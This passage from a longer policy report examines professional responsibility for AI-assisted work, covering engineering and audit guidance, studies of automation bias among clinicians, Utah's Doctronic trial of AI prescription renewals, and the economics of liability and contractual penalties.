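| Texas | Review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles | Advice on existing rules |
| North Carolina | Control all the data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without AI | Guidelines based on existing rules |
| NCEES | Check the output independently and document methods, data sources and assumptions | A position that state boards may adopt |
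| Newfoundland and Labrador | Test the tool on problems with known answers, verify its output and disclose its role | A guideline; ignoring it could lead to discipline |

All four keep the engineer responsible and require her to be competent in the subject herself. They differ most on when she must get involved. An engineer who first sees an AI design when it is finished, and then reviews it thoroughly, could plausibly meet the Texas guidance. North Carolina expects her to examine and direct the work while it is in progress. NCEES's older rules on responsible charge expect the same for work by human assistants.

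North Carolina's requirement doesn't say that the engineer must work by hand, so an engineer could meet it even for a large design. Suppose an AI system designs a tower's steel frame with 5,000 beams, columns and braces. Calculating them all on paper would take too long, and engineers have used computers for such work for decades. The engineer could enter the frame into a conventional analysis program, which solves known equations in a fixed way, and use it to check every member against the building code.

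She would still need some hand calculations to catch a mistake in the model itself. For a simple beam under an even load, the greatest bending moment is:

M = wL² ÷ 8

Here w is the load per meter and L is the span. A beam that spans 8 meters and carries 20 kilonewtons per meter should have a moment of 160 kilonewton-meters. If the AI calculates 80, it may have left out half the load. An error like that affects the whole floor, so checking a few beams would reveal it.

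Random checks usually miss isolated errors. If five of a structure's 5,000 members are too weak and an engineer checks 100 at random, she has only about a 10% chance of finding one. The fatal joint in the Hyatt walkways was a local detail of this kind. She therefore needs software that tests every member, and she needs to personally check any connection whose failure could bring down much of the structure.

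The requirement is harder to meet when the AI has searched 100,000 possible layouts for the lightest one. The engineer could show that the chosen frame is strong enough without being able to repeat the search or prove that no lighter frame exists. Public safety depends on the frame's strength, so the board would be sensible to accept an independent analysis that confirms the design, even if the engineer could not have found it herself. If an AI predicts wind pressure on an unusual shape and no reliable formula exists, she might need a wind tunnel test.

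The guidelines don't define AI, and software companies keep adding AI to conventional engineering programs, so an engineer may not know whether her second program counts as independent. The guidelines also require her to be able to reproduce the output, but she may not have done so. The board asks for records of inputs, calculations and validation, but would normally examine them only after a complaint.

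### AI in audits

Auditors, like engineers, remain responsible for work they do with software. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has no separate standard for AI. Under its general standards, the engagement partner is responsible for the audit, regardless of how the team gathered the evidence.

New PCAOB amendments on using technology to analyze electronic data apply to 2026 audits. Auditors must evaluate whether the data are reliable and investigate the items the analysis flags. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, the PCAOB has said these amendments don't deal specifically with AI or with how firms govern it. Auditors mostly use generative AI for research and drafting, and firms assume the existing standards allow this, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed it.

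In 2026 the PCAOB asked the public to comment on its strategy through 2030, including how its standards should deal with AI. Auditors asked for steady guidance, and the Texas Society of CPAs suggested a "rapid response" group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The firm RSM wanted inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had used sound judgment rather than on formalities in the paperwork.

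Inspectors have already criticized firms that used AI to look for suspicious accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated the tool, what data it used, or how they dealt with false alarms. CalCPA notes that this counts as a deficiency even if the AI was right. Without a record of what the tool was set to find, a partner can't tell whether a clean result means the accounts are sound or the tool missed something. The firms' objection to excessive paperwork still has some merit, since a PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could make AI more burdensome to defend than checking samples by hand.

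Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance works through an example of a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors should document. The regulator also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. The firms could show that they had approved a tool, but had little evidence of whether it improved audits.

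Reviewers may also become less skilled. In the PCAOB speech *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a board member told accounting students that junior auditors learn judgment by doing basic procedures. If AI takes over those procedures, future auditors will have to review work they have never done themselves.

### Whether reviewers catch AI's mistakes

In a study published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 messages in a simulated patient portal, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors.

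The sample was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. This is mildly encouraging, but a doctor who shortens a message or makes it friendlier may still overlook a wrong dose.

Randomized studies have found that wrong advice can make doctors less accurate. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased advice.

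Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. They each worked on six cases with advice from a language model. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

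Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well 40 clinicians could find torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their error rate from 12.8% to 3.6%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This figure is widely cited, including in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). Those errors made up about 1.6% of all diagnoses made with AI.

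Reviewers also tend to miss more when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find particular objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI drafts behave similarly, each remaining error becomes more likely to get past them as the AI improves. The total can still fall:

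Errors that reach the client = errors in the draft × share the reviewer misses

If a tool makes 10 errors in 100 drafts and the reviewer misses 10% of them, one error reaches the client. With a better tool that makes only one error in 100 drafts, an average of 0.3 errors reach the client even if the reviewer misses 30% of them. The client is better off, although the review before signing catches an average of 0.7 errors instead of nine.

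### Designs that improve review

One remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less, so an employer or software company might be tempted to remove them. An engineer could similarly estimate the load on a building's foundations before opening the AI's calculations.

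Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice when it is most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that often misled clinicians, and estimated that hiding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They did not test this on a new group of clinicians.

Software can also direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful answers. Demir gave models excerpts from court opinions and asked them to choose the holding, the point of law that a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 excerpts, none of the listed holdings was correct, but ordinary language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of these. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a second type of model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. The other answers went to a person. The second model can miss the same mistakes as the first, but a lawyer gets a shorter list to examine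 closely.

These methods work only if the reviewer has enough time and authority to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces harm. An overseer must be able to recognize an error and have the power to correct it. The paper warns that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no real ability to prevent. A doctor with 1.2 seconds to review each insurance claim would be in that position however well the review screen was designed.

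### When the signer overrides a correct answer

A careful reviewer can also make a good answer worse. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, where both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

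Suppose a physician reviews 100 diagnoses from a system that is right 80% of the time:

Net gain = AI errors corrected − correct AI answers changed to wrong ones

If she corrects half of the 20 errors, she gains 10 correct diagnoses. But if she also changes more than 10 of the 80 correct answers to wrong ones, her review leaves patients worse off. To avoid that, she has to leave at least seven out of eight correct answers alone, which is difficult if she would often have reached a different diagnosis herself.

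Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were more accurate than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate. In the latter case, requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis could increase errors, unless the doctor is good at recognizing which answers to change.

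The simulated cases don't show that hospitals have reached that point. In these cases, someone has already described the patient's symptoms in medical language, and test results are available on request. A real patient may forget a symptom, hide how much they drink or look much sicker than their blood tests suggest. Real tests take time, carry risks and sometimes give false results. Journals also choose cases because they are unusual and instructive, whereas many people who see a generalist have a minor illness or nothing seriously wrong. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for them.

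Scoring only whether a diagnosis is correct also treats all mistakes alike. Missing a heart attack is far worse than confusing two mild infections, so a physician who prevented a few deadly errors could be worth having even if she lowered the overall score. Microsoft's comparison of AI with physicians doesn't measure the effect of a physician's sign-off. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the AI's original diagnoses with the ones physicians approved after review, in ordinary patients, and track what happened to those patients.

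## Utah's trial of prescriptions without a doctor's signature, 2026

In December 2025 Doctronic, a company that gives free health advice through a chatbot, began renewing prescriptions in Utah with an AI system, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced the program the next month in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), which described the system as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. If the trial reaches its final phase, the software will send most renewals to a pharmacy without a doctor looking at them first. So far, doctors have been reviewing the AI's decisions about real patients, and their reviews provide some of the evidence that simulated cases can't.

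### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives certain rules for a limited trial. The office can't waive another agency's rules on its own, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. To waive rules for Doctronic, it needed the consent of the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's medical licensing law.

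The office, the division and the company signed their contract in October 2025. Its text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), gives Doctronic 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the service as still running in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

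Under the agreement:

- The division won't act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize renewals.
- The AI counts as meeting the state's telehealth rules on taking a medical history, including a limit on treatment that relies on a history the patient supplies, as long as it follows the agreed steps.
- The AI doesn't have to create a medical record, keep it and make it available to the patient, as telehealth providers normally must.
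- The division won't discipline a doctor solely for being the "named prescriber" on the AI's renewals, provided that the doctor relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient.

Under the last of these terms, a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it. An engineer who let her seal be used like this could lose her license for plan stamping. In Utah, the pharmacy would still see a licensed doctor's name, but the licensing division has promised not to hold the doctor responsible for the lack of review.

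In an interview for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the program as "giving something that is not human a medical license." Legally, Doctronic has less than a license, because the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas a doctor accused of misconduct is entitled to a hearing. This makes it easier to stop a dangerous system quickly, but ending the agreement would not take away any individual's right to practice medicine.

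The agreement leaves federal law, privacy laws and patients' right to sue in force. The Durham-Humphrey Amendment still requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law," and a promise not to punish unlicensed practice isn't obviously the same as a license. That question doesn't need an answer while a licensed doctor approves each renewal, but it would once doctors' names appeared on renewals they hadn't individually approved.

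The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial can therefore continue without a decision on whether its final phase would comply with the amendment. A bill in Congress would let some AI systems count as practitioners. The DEA's stricter signing rules don't apply because the trial excludes controlled substances.

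### A renewal, step by step

The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*. They range from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals. Each renewal costs $4 and goes as follows:

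1. The patient confirms that they live in Utah, creates an account, and acknowledges a notice that they are dealing with an AI and can complain to the state.
2. An outside company checks the patient's identity to the federal standard that New York's notary regulators first proposed for online platforms.
3. The patient photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
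4. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
5. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
6. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
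7. The renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label saying that it came from an AI. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

In the final phase, the pharmacist would usually be the only licensed person to check a renewal before the patient received the drug. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can get information that Doctronic's AI can't, such as by measuring the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. But the agreement doesn't require the pharmacist to take that measurement.

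Doctronic's application cited a study of its AI in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different task, since patients with a sore throat or a rash present different problems from those who have taken the same heart drug for five years.

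### Three phases

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | Everyone after that | Cases that the AI, a patient or a pharmacist refers to them, plus 5–10% of renewals each month |

Later descriptions differ from the signed text. According to Nonalgorithmic, the limits of 250 and 1,000 apply to requests within each group of medicines, which would be much more cautious. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart drugs and mental health drugs. If those are the groups, doctors would review at least 2,250 requests before sending and another 9,000 afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only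 10% of cases in phase two, which would be much less cautious. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so either description could reflect a later change.

Passing 250 patients isn't enough to move the trial to its next phase either. The system must first show consistent safety, officials wrote in an April 2026 letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trial was in phase one then and remained there about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, although Doctronic had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to fully automate renewals soon.

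The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If the limits apply by drug group and only completed renewals count, at most two groups could have reached 250. Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the later phases as part of the trial's design but doesn't report that either has begun. The trial is therefore probably still in phase one, at least for most drugs. Utah has formally waived the requirement for a doctor's decision, but doctors have continued to make one.

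### How often doctors agreed with the AI

In May the state released figures for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctronic's own doctors then reviewed the decisions.

Press accounts say doctors agreed with the AI either 91% or 97% of the time, and both figures come from the state's data sheet. When the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor to review it agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

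Neither account gives the number of cases. The table shows what the percentages would mean for 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agrees | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor finds this overcautious | 87 |

Counting both kinds of decision, the reviewing doctor agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. This summarizes its performance better than 97%, because a rule that needs only one of two doctors to approve will produce a high figure almost automatically. If each doctor approved 91% of renewals independently of the other, then:

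Chance that at least one approves = 1 − 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 99%

The actual figure was lower because the second doctor approved only about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. Those cases were evidently more doubtful than the rest, so differences in strictness between doctors don't fully explain the disagreements. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

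The doctors knew what the AI had recommended, which could have made them more likely to agree with it, like the doctors who let errors through in Biro's experiment. Utah could measure this effect by asking some reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer. But the reviewers had more time than the foreclosure signers, because Doctronic received only about eight requests a day from January through September.

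A more serious limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys and the AI had no laboratory results, the doctor might make the same mistake as the AI and approve the renewal.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. Patients would benefit if the change affected only the 87 unnecessary referrals in the table. But a less cautious system might also approve some of the 193 cases that did need a doctor, and the published agreement rates would no longer apply. The AI office said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

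### The data through September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 (at most 26%).

That seems to contradict the earlier finding that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which would be about 1,670 of the 2,317. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many people may not have reached the medical questions, because the software couldn't read their label or their drug wasn't on the list. Even for requests "completed by the AI," phase one requires a doctor's approval before anything goes to the pharmacy.

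In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. That is roughly 2% if doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The higher figure is probably closer, because 3% of the AI's recommendations in the first five months were accepted by neither doctor.

The state has begun an independent review of the company's figures, but the reviewers are ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit, although the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

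### What a small trial can show about rare harms

Doctronic has said that the trial has caused no adverse events. With so few renewals, a clean record is weak evidence about rare harms. If each renewal independently has a probability p of causing harm, then:

Chance of no harm in n renewals = (1 − p)ⁿ

When n renewals produce no cases of harm, statisticians often set the upper limit on the true rate of harm at about 3 ÷ n, the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For 600 renewals, that limit is 0.5%, or one in 200. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 renewals without a case of harm.

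Someone would also have to find out what happened to the patients. A patient who bleeds because of a wrong dose of a blood thinner could go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. When a drug has stopped working, the harm may develop over years. The agreement requires the company to report the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but gives less detail about how it should look for them.

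The clean record is also the joint result of the AI and the doctors who checked it, so the 13 flagged renewals are better evidence of what might happen without those doctors. In phase three, a monthly sample of 5–10% would include about one of the 13 on average. The chance of missing all 13 is 25% with a 10% sample and 51% with a 5% sample. Even if a reviewer found one, the patient would probably have received the drug already.

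Many of the 13 renewals might have done no harm. The state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that after about three months Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its doctors and the AI as worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk." It also reported no robust evidence of benefits yet. People are also harmed when they forget or can't obtain their medicine, so an imperfect system could still improve health if it kept enough of them on the right drugs. The trial would have to measure how many patients took their medicine more regularly, which the state planned to do mainly in the later phases.

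### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the agreement only once patients could use the service, more than ten weeks after officials had signed it. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to the state and recommended suspending the program immediately. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a medical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or new drug interactions, or notice that the treatment no longer works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

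Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, said he often finds that patients' circumstances have changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he told the Associated Press.

The state refused the next day. Officials said a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the board's role was advisory. They also suggested that board members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing their letter outside a public meeting. Perrone reported that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the trial. The AI office later set up a working group with the medical board.

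Other organizations supported the board. The American College of Physicians objected to any AI approving renewals without a doctor's review at the time of renewal, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejected the idea that renewals were a low-risk administrative task. Both objections apply more to phases two and three than to the system as it has operated so far. The state gave the board the same answer, but its members had good reason to object before doctors stopped checking.

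### How carefully doctors renew prescriptions

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered its critics at greater length in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The critics had complained that the AI did not have access to patients' full medical records. The office argued that human prescribers often don't use them either. In many practices, renewal requests go into a queue, and a doctor covering for a colleague approves them with little review of recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never treated. A Utah pharmacist may supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

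The office defended the trial partly by arguing that the doctor's signature it replaced often involved little judgment. It is fair to compare Doctronic with ordinary practice, because patients choose between Doctronic and the care they can get. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Doctronic also gives every patient the full set of questions, which a hurried doctor may skip.

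But the memorandum acknowledged that there was little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. It also conceded two weaknesses in its comparison. First, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Second, a patient's earlier records are most useful in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's main business. An emergency refill gives the patient time to reach a doctor, whereas Doctronic offers a substitute for that contact.

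Utah could test the office's argument by having the doctors who review Doctronic's cases also review a random sample of ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, without telling them which came from the AI. If they found that 3% of the ordinary renewals were unsafe or lacked essential information too, the AI would look no worse than current practice, but if they found only 0.5%, the office's comparison would be much less convincing.

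The memorandum set out three policies on medical records. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only after obtaining the patient's record or arranging a free video visit. The office preferred a second policy, under which Doctronic would recommend these steps on the first or second visit. A patient who declined could still get the renewal, and Doctronic would record the reason for declining. The third policy was to leave the trial unchanged.

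The office said a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the same memorandum it proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs on that list:

- Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor at about 90 days, and need current laboratory results on file.
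- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.
- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

These proposals suggest the critics found gaps in the original list. According to the state's slides, one drug, probably flecainide, has come off the list, and Utah has improved the requirements on medical records and clarified the process for certain drugs.

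### Missing test results and divided responsibility

On August 31 Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, published a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They noted that public documents did not show that the AI could see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The agreement has the AI refer complicated cases to a doctor, but they wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

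Patients taking levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, for example, need blood tests to check the dose. The AI can ask whether a patient has had the test, and the patient can truthfully say yes without knowing that the result was abnormal. A doctor who opened the patient's chart could see the result, but so could software connected to it. Better access to records would therefore answer this objection without bringing back the doctor's signature.

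The critique's other main argument is that automated renewal makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. When a doctor renews a prescription wrongly, the patient can identify the doctor, the licensing board and the malpractice insurer. When an automated renewal is wrong, responsibility could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state agency, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Each could blame another, as the engineers and the steel fabricator did after the Hyatt walkways fell.

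Doctronic's terms made this worse. According to the AI office's description in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also limited damages to $200 or the fees a customer had paid over six months, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the limit above $200.

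The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit on damages lifted for the trial, reasoning that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The state's slides list new terms clarifying liability among the trial's improvements. But Jaiswal and colleagues' August article still described terms that denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration, so the changes either came too late for the article or did not go as far as the office wanted.

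Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance makes the company more likely to be able to pay a large award, but a patient must first show that the company is liable. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not decided whether a company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. The agreement preserves patients' existing legal remedies but doesn't create new ones.

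The waiver on medical records could also make a claim harder to prove. Doctronic doesn't have to give patients the medical record that other telehealth providers must supply. It must log every step of the AI's decision for review, and that log could be better evidence than a doctor's brief note, but an injured patient might need a lawsuit or the state's help to obtain it.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

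Utah has extended the approach to other companies and other kinds of care. It signed a separate agreement with Legion Health by the spring. In October it added three trials, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI among the participating companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

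The acne trial lasts a year and covers mild to moderate cases. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), although TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reported that the AI would prescribe without direct human oversight. TechSpot may have been describing where the trial could lead, since all three October trials could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

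A first prescription gives software a larger role than a renewal does, even for acne. When Doctronic renews a blood pressure drug, a licensed person has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen the drug. If the acne trial stops requiring a doctor's review, nobody with a license will have done any of this. A high agreement rate for renewals would therefore be little evidence that the AI can diagnose a rash correctly.

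Mello had warned in *JAMA Health Forum* in March about this kind of "scope creep," in which a system accepted for one task is then used for others with less scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that its system is safe. Utah has not relaxed its scrutiny so far, since it has kept doctors' review in the acne trial and hired evaluators. But the slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals and include a request for members' help in assessing them.

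## Liability and insurance for AI-assisted work, 2019 to 2026

Utah waived the requirement that a doctor decide on prescription renewals but left patients free to sue. Lawmakers also rely heavily on the threat of lawsuits when they require a professional's signature on other documents. Licensing boards can't watch professionals read what they sign, but professionals may read more carefully if a court can make them pay for harm caused by a document they didn't read.

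### When careful review pays

A signer who cared only about money would review a document carefully if:

Cost of review < fall in the chance of a penalized error × penalty

Suppose a radiologist signs scan reports drafted by AI, and a careful review takes ten minutes and costs $30. Suppose also that 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, review catches three-quarters of those, and one uncaught error in 100 leads to a malpractice payment. Such payments in radiology averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Review would cut the chance of a payment from 0.02% to 0.005% per report, which reduces expected malpractice payments by about $52 per report, more than the $30 cost of the review.

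Now suppose she has 10,000 reports a month, as many documents as Jeffrey Stephan's team brought him at GMAC. Reviewing them all would cost $300,000 and take about 1,670 hours, so the hospital would need ten full-time radiologists. Their reviews would prevent 150 errors and an average of 1.5 payments. The table shows how the result depends on who pays and how often errors are discovered.

| Situation | What reviewing 10,000 reports saves | Is it worth $300,000? |
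|---|---|---|
| One error in 100 leads to a payment | $516,000 a month | Yes |
| One error in 200 leads to a payment | $258,000 a month | No |
| The signer pays, but has only $200,000 to lose | At most $200,000, once | No |
| The employer pays all damages | Nothing for the signer; $516,000 a month for the employer | Yes, if the employer decides |

The incentive to review weakens most directly when errors are rarely detected. With these numbers, review costs more than it saves once fewer than about one error in 170 leads to a payment. Opponents easily find lawyers' false citations, but the penalties are small. At the median American sanction of $3,000, and with the same costs and error rates, checking would save money only if courts penalized at least two-thirds of the errors. This calculation leaves out the clients a sanctioned lawyer may lose.

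The risk of losing a license is harder to price. Florida suspended two engineers' licenses in a year, against 41,603 renewals. If both suspensions had ended careers, and each had cost the engineer $2 million in future earnings, the average expected loss would be about $96, or the cost of three ten-minute reviews. A careless engineer's risk is higher than average, but she may not know by how much.

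When an employer pays the damages, the signer has little money at stake and may risk her job by slowing down. This isn't necessarily bad for safety, because the employer usually has more to lose and can hire more reviewers. The threat of liability may therefore work better on the employer than on the signer. But it works only if the employer expects to pay, and Cigna saved a great deal of money by leaving files unread.

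### Penalties large enough to show that someone is checking

A larger penalty can make up for rare detection. If only one error in 100 is detected, a penalty of 100 times the harm would restore the incentive. Malpractice courts normally award only the loss, but a client could write a higher penalty into a contract. In September 2026 Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, published a mathematical model of how large a penalty courts would enforce.

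In the model, a client can't see whether a firm's experts could really take over if its AI failed. The firm could prove it by promising to pay a multiple of the client's loss, since a firm without such experts would find that promise too expensive. To compensate the client on average, the multiple must allow for failures that the client can't prove:

Smallest useful multiple = 1 ÷ chance of proving a failure

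For a company audit, Bauer assumes an 82% chance of proof. If the auditors check the AI's work with a closely related model, both models may make the same mistake. The chance of proof might then fall to 49%, and the firm would have to promise to pay about twice the loss. The firm would also need enough money to pay, and a court would have to be willing to enforce the promise.

Since 2015, English courts have enforced an agreed penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects, while American courts compare the penalty with the actual or expected loss.

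Bauer assumes that an English court would count access to capable human experts as a legitimate interest only where such promises separate capable firms from the rest. The court would then enforce the full penalty, and otherwise it would award only the loss. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. If lawyers expect courts to award only the loss, the promises don't separate capable firms from the rest, so courts see no legitimate interest and award only the loss. If lawyers expect more than about 1.8 times the loss, expectations rise to the maximum, which Bauer sets at four times the loss for England. Under other assumptions, the threshold is between about 1.6 and 2.2 times the loss.

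This second outcome does not occur in the United States. Courts there award damages equal to the loss, and a promise to pay only that amount can never prove that the human oversight is real.

In the model, if losing insurance cut a firm's ability to pay to 1.5 times the loss for three periods, English expectations would drop below the tipping point and stay low after the insurance returned.

A computer checked the core of the proof, so the doubts concern the assumptions. The English result depends on an interest that no court has recognized. Firms can also avoid the rules on penalties by writing the payment as a price adjustment. The American result needs fewer assumptions, because compensation for proven losses deters too little whenever some failures can't be proved.

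### Moral crumple zones

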